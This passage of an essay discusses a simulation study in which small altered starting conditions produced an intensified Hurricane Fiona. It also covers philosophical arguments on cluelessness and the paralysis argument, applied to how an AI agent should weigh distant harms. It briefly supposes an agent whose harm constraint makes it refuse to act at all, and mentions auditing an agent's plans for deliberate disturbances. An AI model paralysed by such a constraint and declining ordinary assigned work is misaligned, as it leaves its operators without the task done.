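| Hurricane | Lowest final pressure, unaltered (hPa) | Altered (hPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona (2022) | 976 | 919 |
| Lee (2023) | 985 | 929 |
| Humberto (2019) | 984 | 936 |
| Maria (2017) | 989 | 930 |
| Gonzalo (2014) | 986 | 922 |

All five altered storms were stronger than Sandy, whose lowest pressure was about 940 hPa. Changes to the weather around Fiona, especially to a trough in the jet stream that later merged with it, mattered more than changes to the hurricane itself. When Hakim and Agrawal instead made 1,000 random changes of similar average size to the starting temperatures, none produced a storm remotely like the altered Fiona.

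This supports the distinction between accidental and deliberate disturbances, because an ordinary act resembles a random change, and none of a thousand random changes achieved what the search did. An auditor could test an agent's plan the same way, by checking whether its disturbance leads to an outcome that random disturbances of the same size almost never produce.

It doesn't show that anyone could steer a real hurricane. The changes were small only relative to the whole atmosphere. They lowered Fiona's starting pressure by 8 hPa and shifted a trough in the jet stream, which no machine can do on demand. Hakim and Agrawal also started from a reconstruction of past weather, whereas an agent would have to measure current weather accurately enough to know which changes to make.

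The model's grid of 2.8 degrees, or roughly 300 kilometres, is also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. Its unaltered forecast gave Fiona a central pressure of 976 hPa, while the real storm's was about 930 to 935. Two finer versions of the model, started from the same altered conditions, still produced a strong storm in nearly the same place, at 927 and 929 hPa, but neither resolved the core. Hakim and Agrawal call this a major weakness and say their results give no probability for such a storm.

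### Cluelessness and paralysis

Moral philosophers face a version of this problem that doesn't depend on the butterfly effect. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman argued that people have no idea what most of the consequences of their acts will be. This threatens consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) explains why the unknown consequences are so large. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does becomes a consequence of the drive. The paper calls chaos theory a red herring, since small causes can have large effects in systems that aren't chaotic.

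The usual reply is that unknown harms and benefits cancel out. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, defends this view, arguing that high stakes we can't see don't undermine ordinary judgments of expected value. If saving a child is as likely to prevent a distant disaster as to cause one, the child's life is still a good reason to act.

This works if harms and benefits of the same size count equally. But most people think it is wrong to kill one healthy person for organs that would save five others. Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, argues that anyone who gives harming extra weight can't let the distant effects cancel. Even a hermit who only tends a garden makes millions of small movements, and some of them will probably lead to deadly storms and prevent others. If n people die and n are saved, the value of acting is

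b + n − wn = b − (w − 1)n

where b is the ordinary benefit and w is the weight on harm. With a benefit of one life, 100 distant deaths and a weight of 6, the total is −499. If staying still merely allows whatever happens, it scores 0. This has the same structure as the data-centre example, where every act carried the same large penalty except doing nothing.

Nye concludes that someone who accepts such a constraint has to waste away or commit suicide, and he rejects the constraint because this is absurd. MacAskill and Mogensen reach a similar result by imagining a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them earns a dollar, but a low total saves a life and a high total kills someone. They say that someone who accepts the constraint shouldn't roll the dice, and that driving to the supermarket is much like rolling them.

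Nye argues against limiting the constraint to intended harms. Suppose you can save five patients either by taking a healthy person's organs or by driving over four people who are blocking the road to the medicine. If only intended harm counts, driving over the four is better, which seems monstrous. He also doesn't think it matters whether the victims are known. If a dictator will shoot five people unless you either shoot one yourself or send killer robots after four strangers picked from a database, sending the robots is clearly worse.

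Lenman would treat unforeseeable effects as morally irrelevant. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that this rule requires a line between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects, and that the line can't be a fixed probability. If people are allowed to ignore any risk below some threshold, they are allowed to press a button with a risk just below it, even when the button could kill a million people instead of one.

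They also deny that another person's voluntary act breaks the connection between an action and a later harm. Someone who sells weapons to a murderous dictator does harm, they argue, even if the dictator would otherwise have bought them elsewhere. But the seller foresees the murders, while a shopper who delays traffic has no idea what a child born as a result will do.

A more promising reply is that the shopper doesn't raise anyone's risk. In the storm example, an act has a 0.09 chance of causing a storm that wouldn't have happened and a 0.09 chance of preventing one that would have. If causing a storm counts six times as much as preventing one, the act looks bad, since 0.09 − 6 × 0.09 is −0.45. But the probability of a storm is 0.1 whether or not the agent acts, so if the extra weight applies only to increases in risk, it doesn't apply here. On that version of the constraint, harms that cancel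 in expectation can be ignored even though causing harm counts for more than conferring a benefit.

MacAskill and Mogensen object with the example of an ambulance whose software will run over a pedestrian whenever that saves more patients. They think a community shouldn't buy it, even though it might lower everyone's risk of death. The objection is serious, but the ambulance differs from a trip to the supermarket because it will at some point detect a particular pedestrian and drive on, making that person's death nearly certain. Like the shopper, though, the community never faces that moment, because the software makes the decision.

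The argument also assumes that staying still merely allows things to happen, which isn't always true. If an earthquake throws one person on top of another, the first can suffocate the second by not moving. Staying still can also prompt other people to act, as an AI's owners would if it did nothing after launch. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they aren't totally confident the argument requires immobility, but think whatever it required instead would be nearly as bad.

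Their own solution is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the distant future. If some acts predictably make the long run better, the effects no longer cancel and doing nothing is no longer the safest choice. A person might reasonably accept this duty, but it would be a strange instruction for a maintenance agent whose designer wanted it to free some disk space and leave everything else alone.
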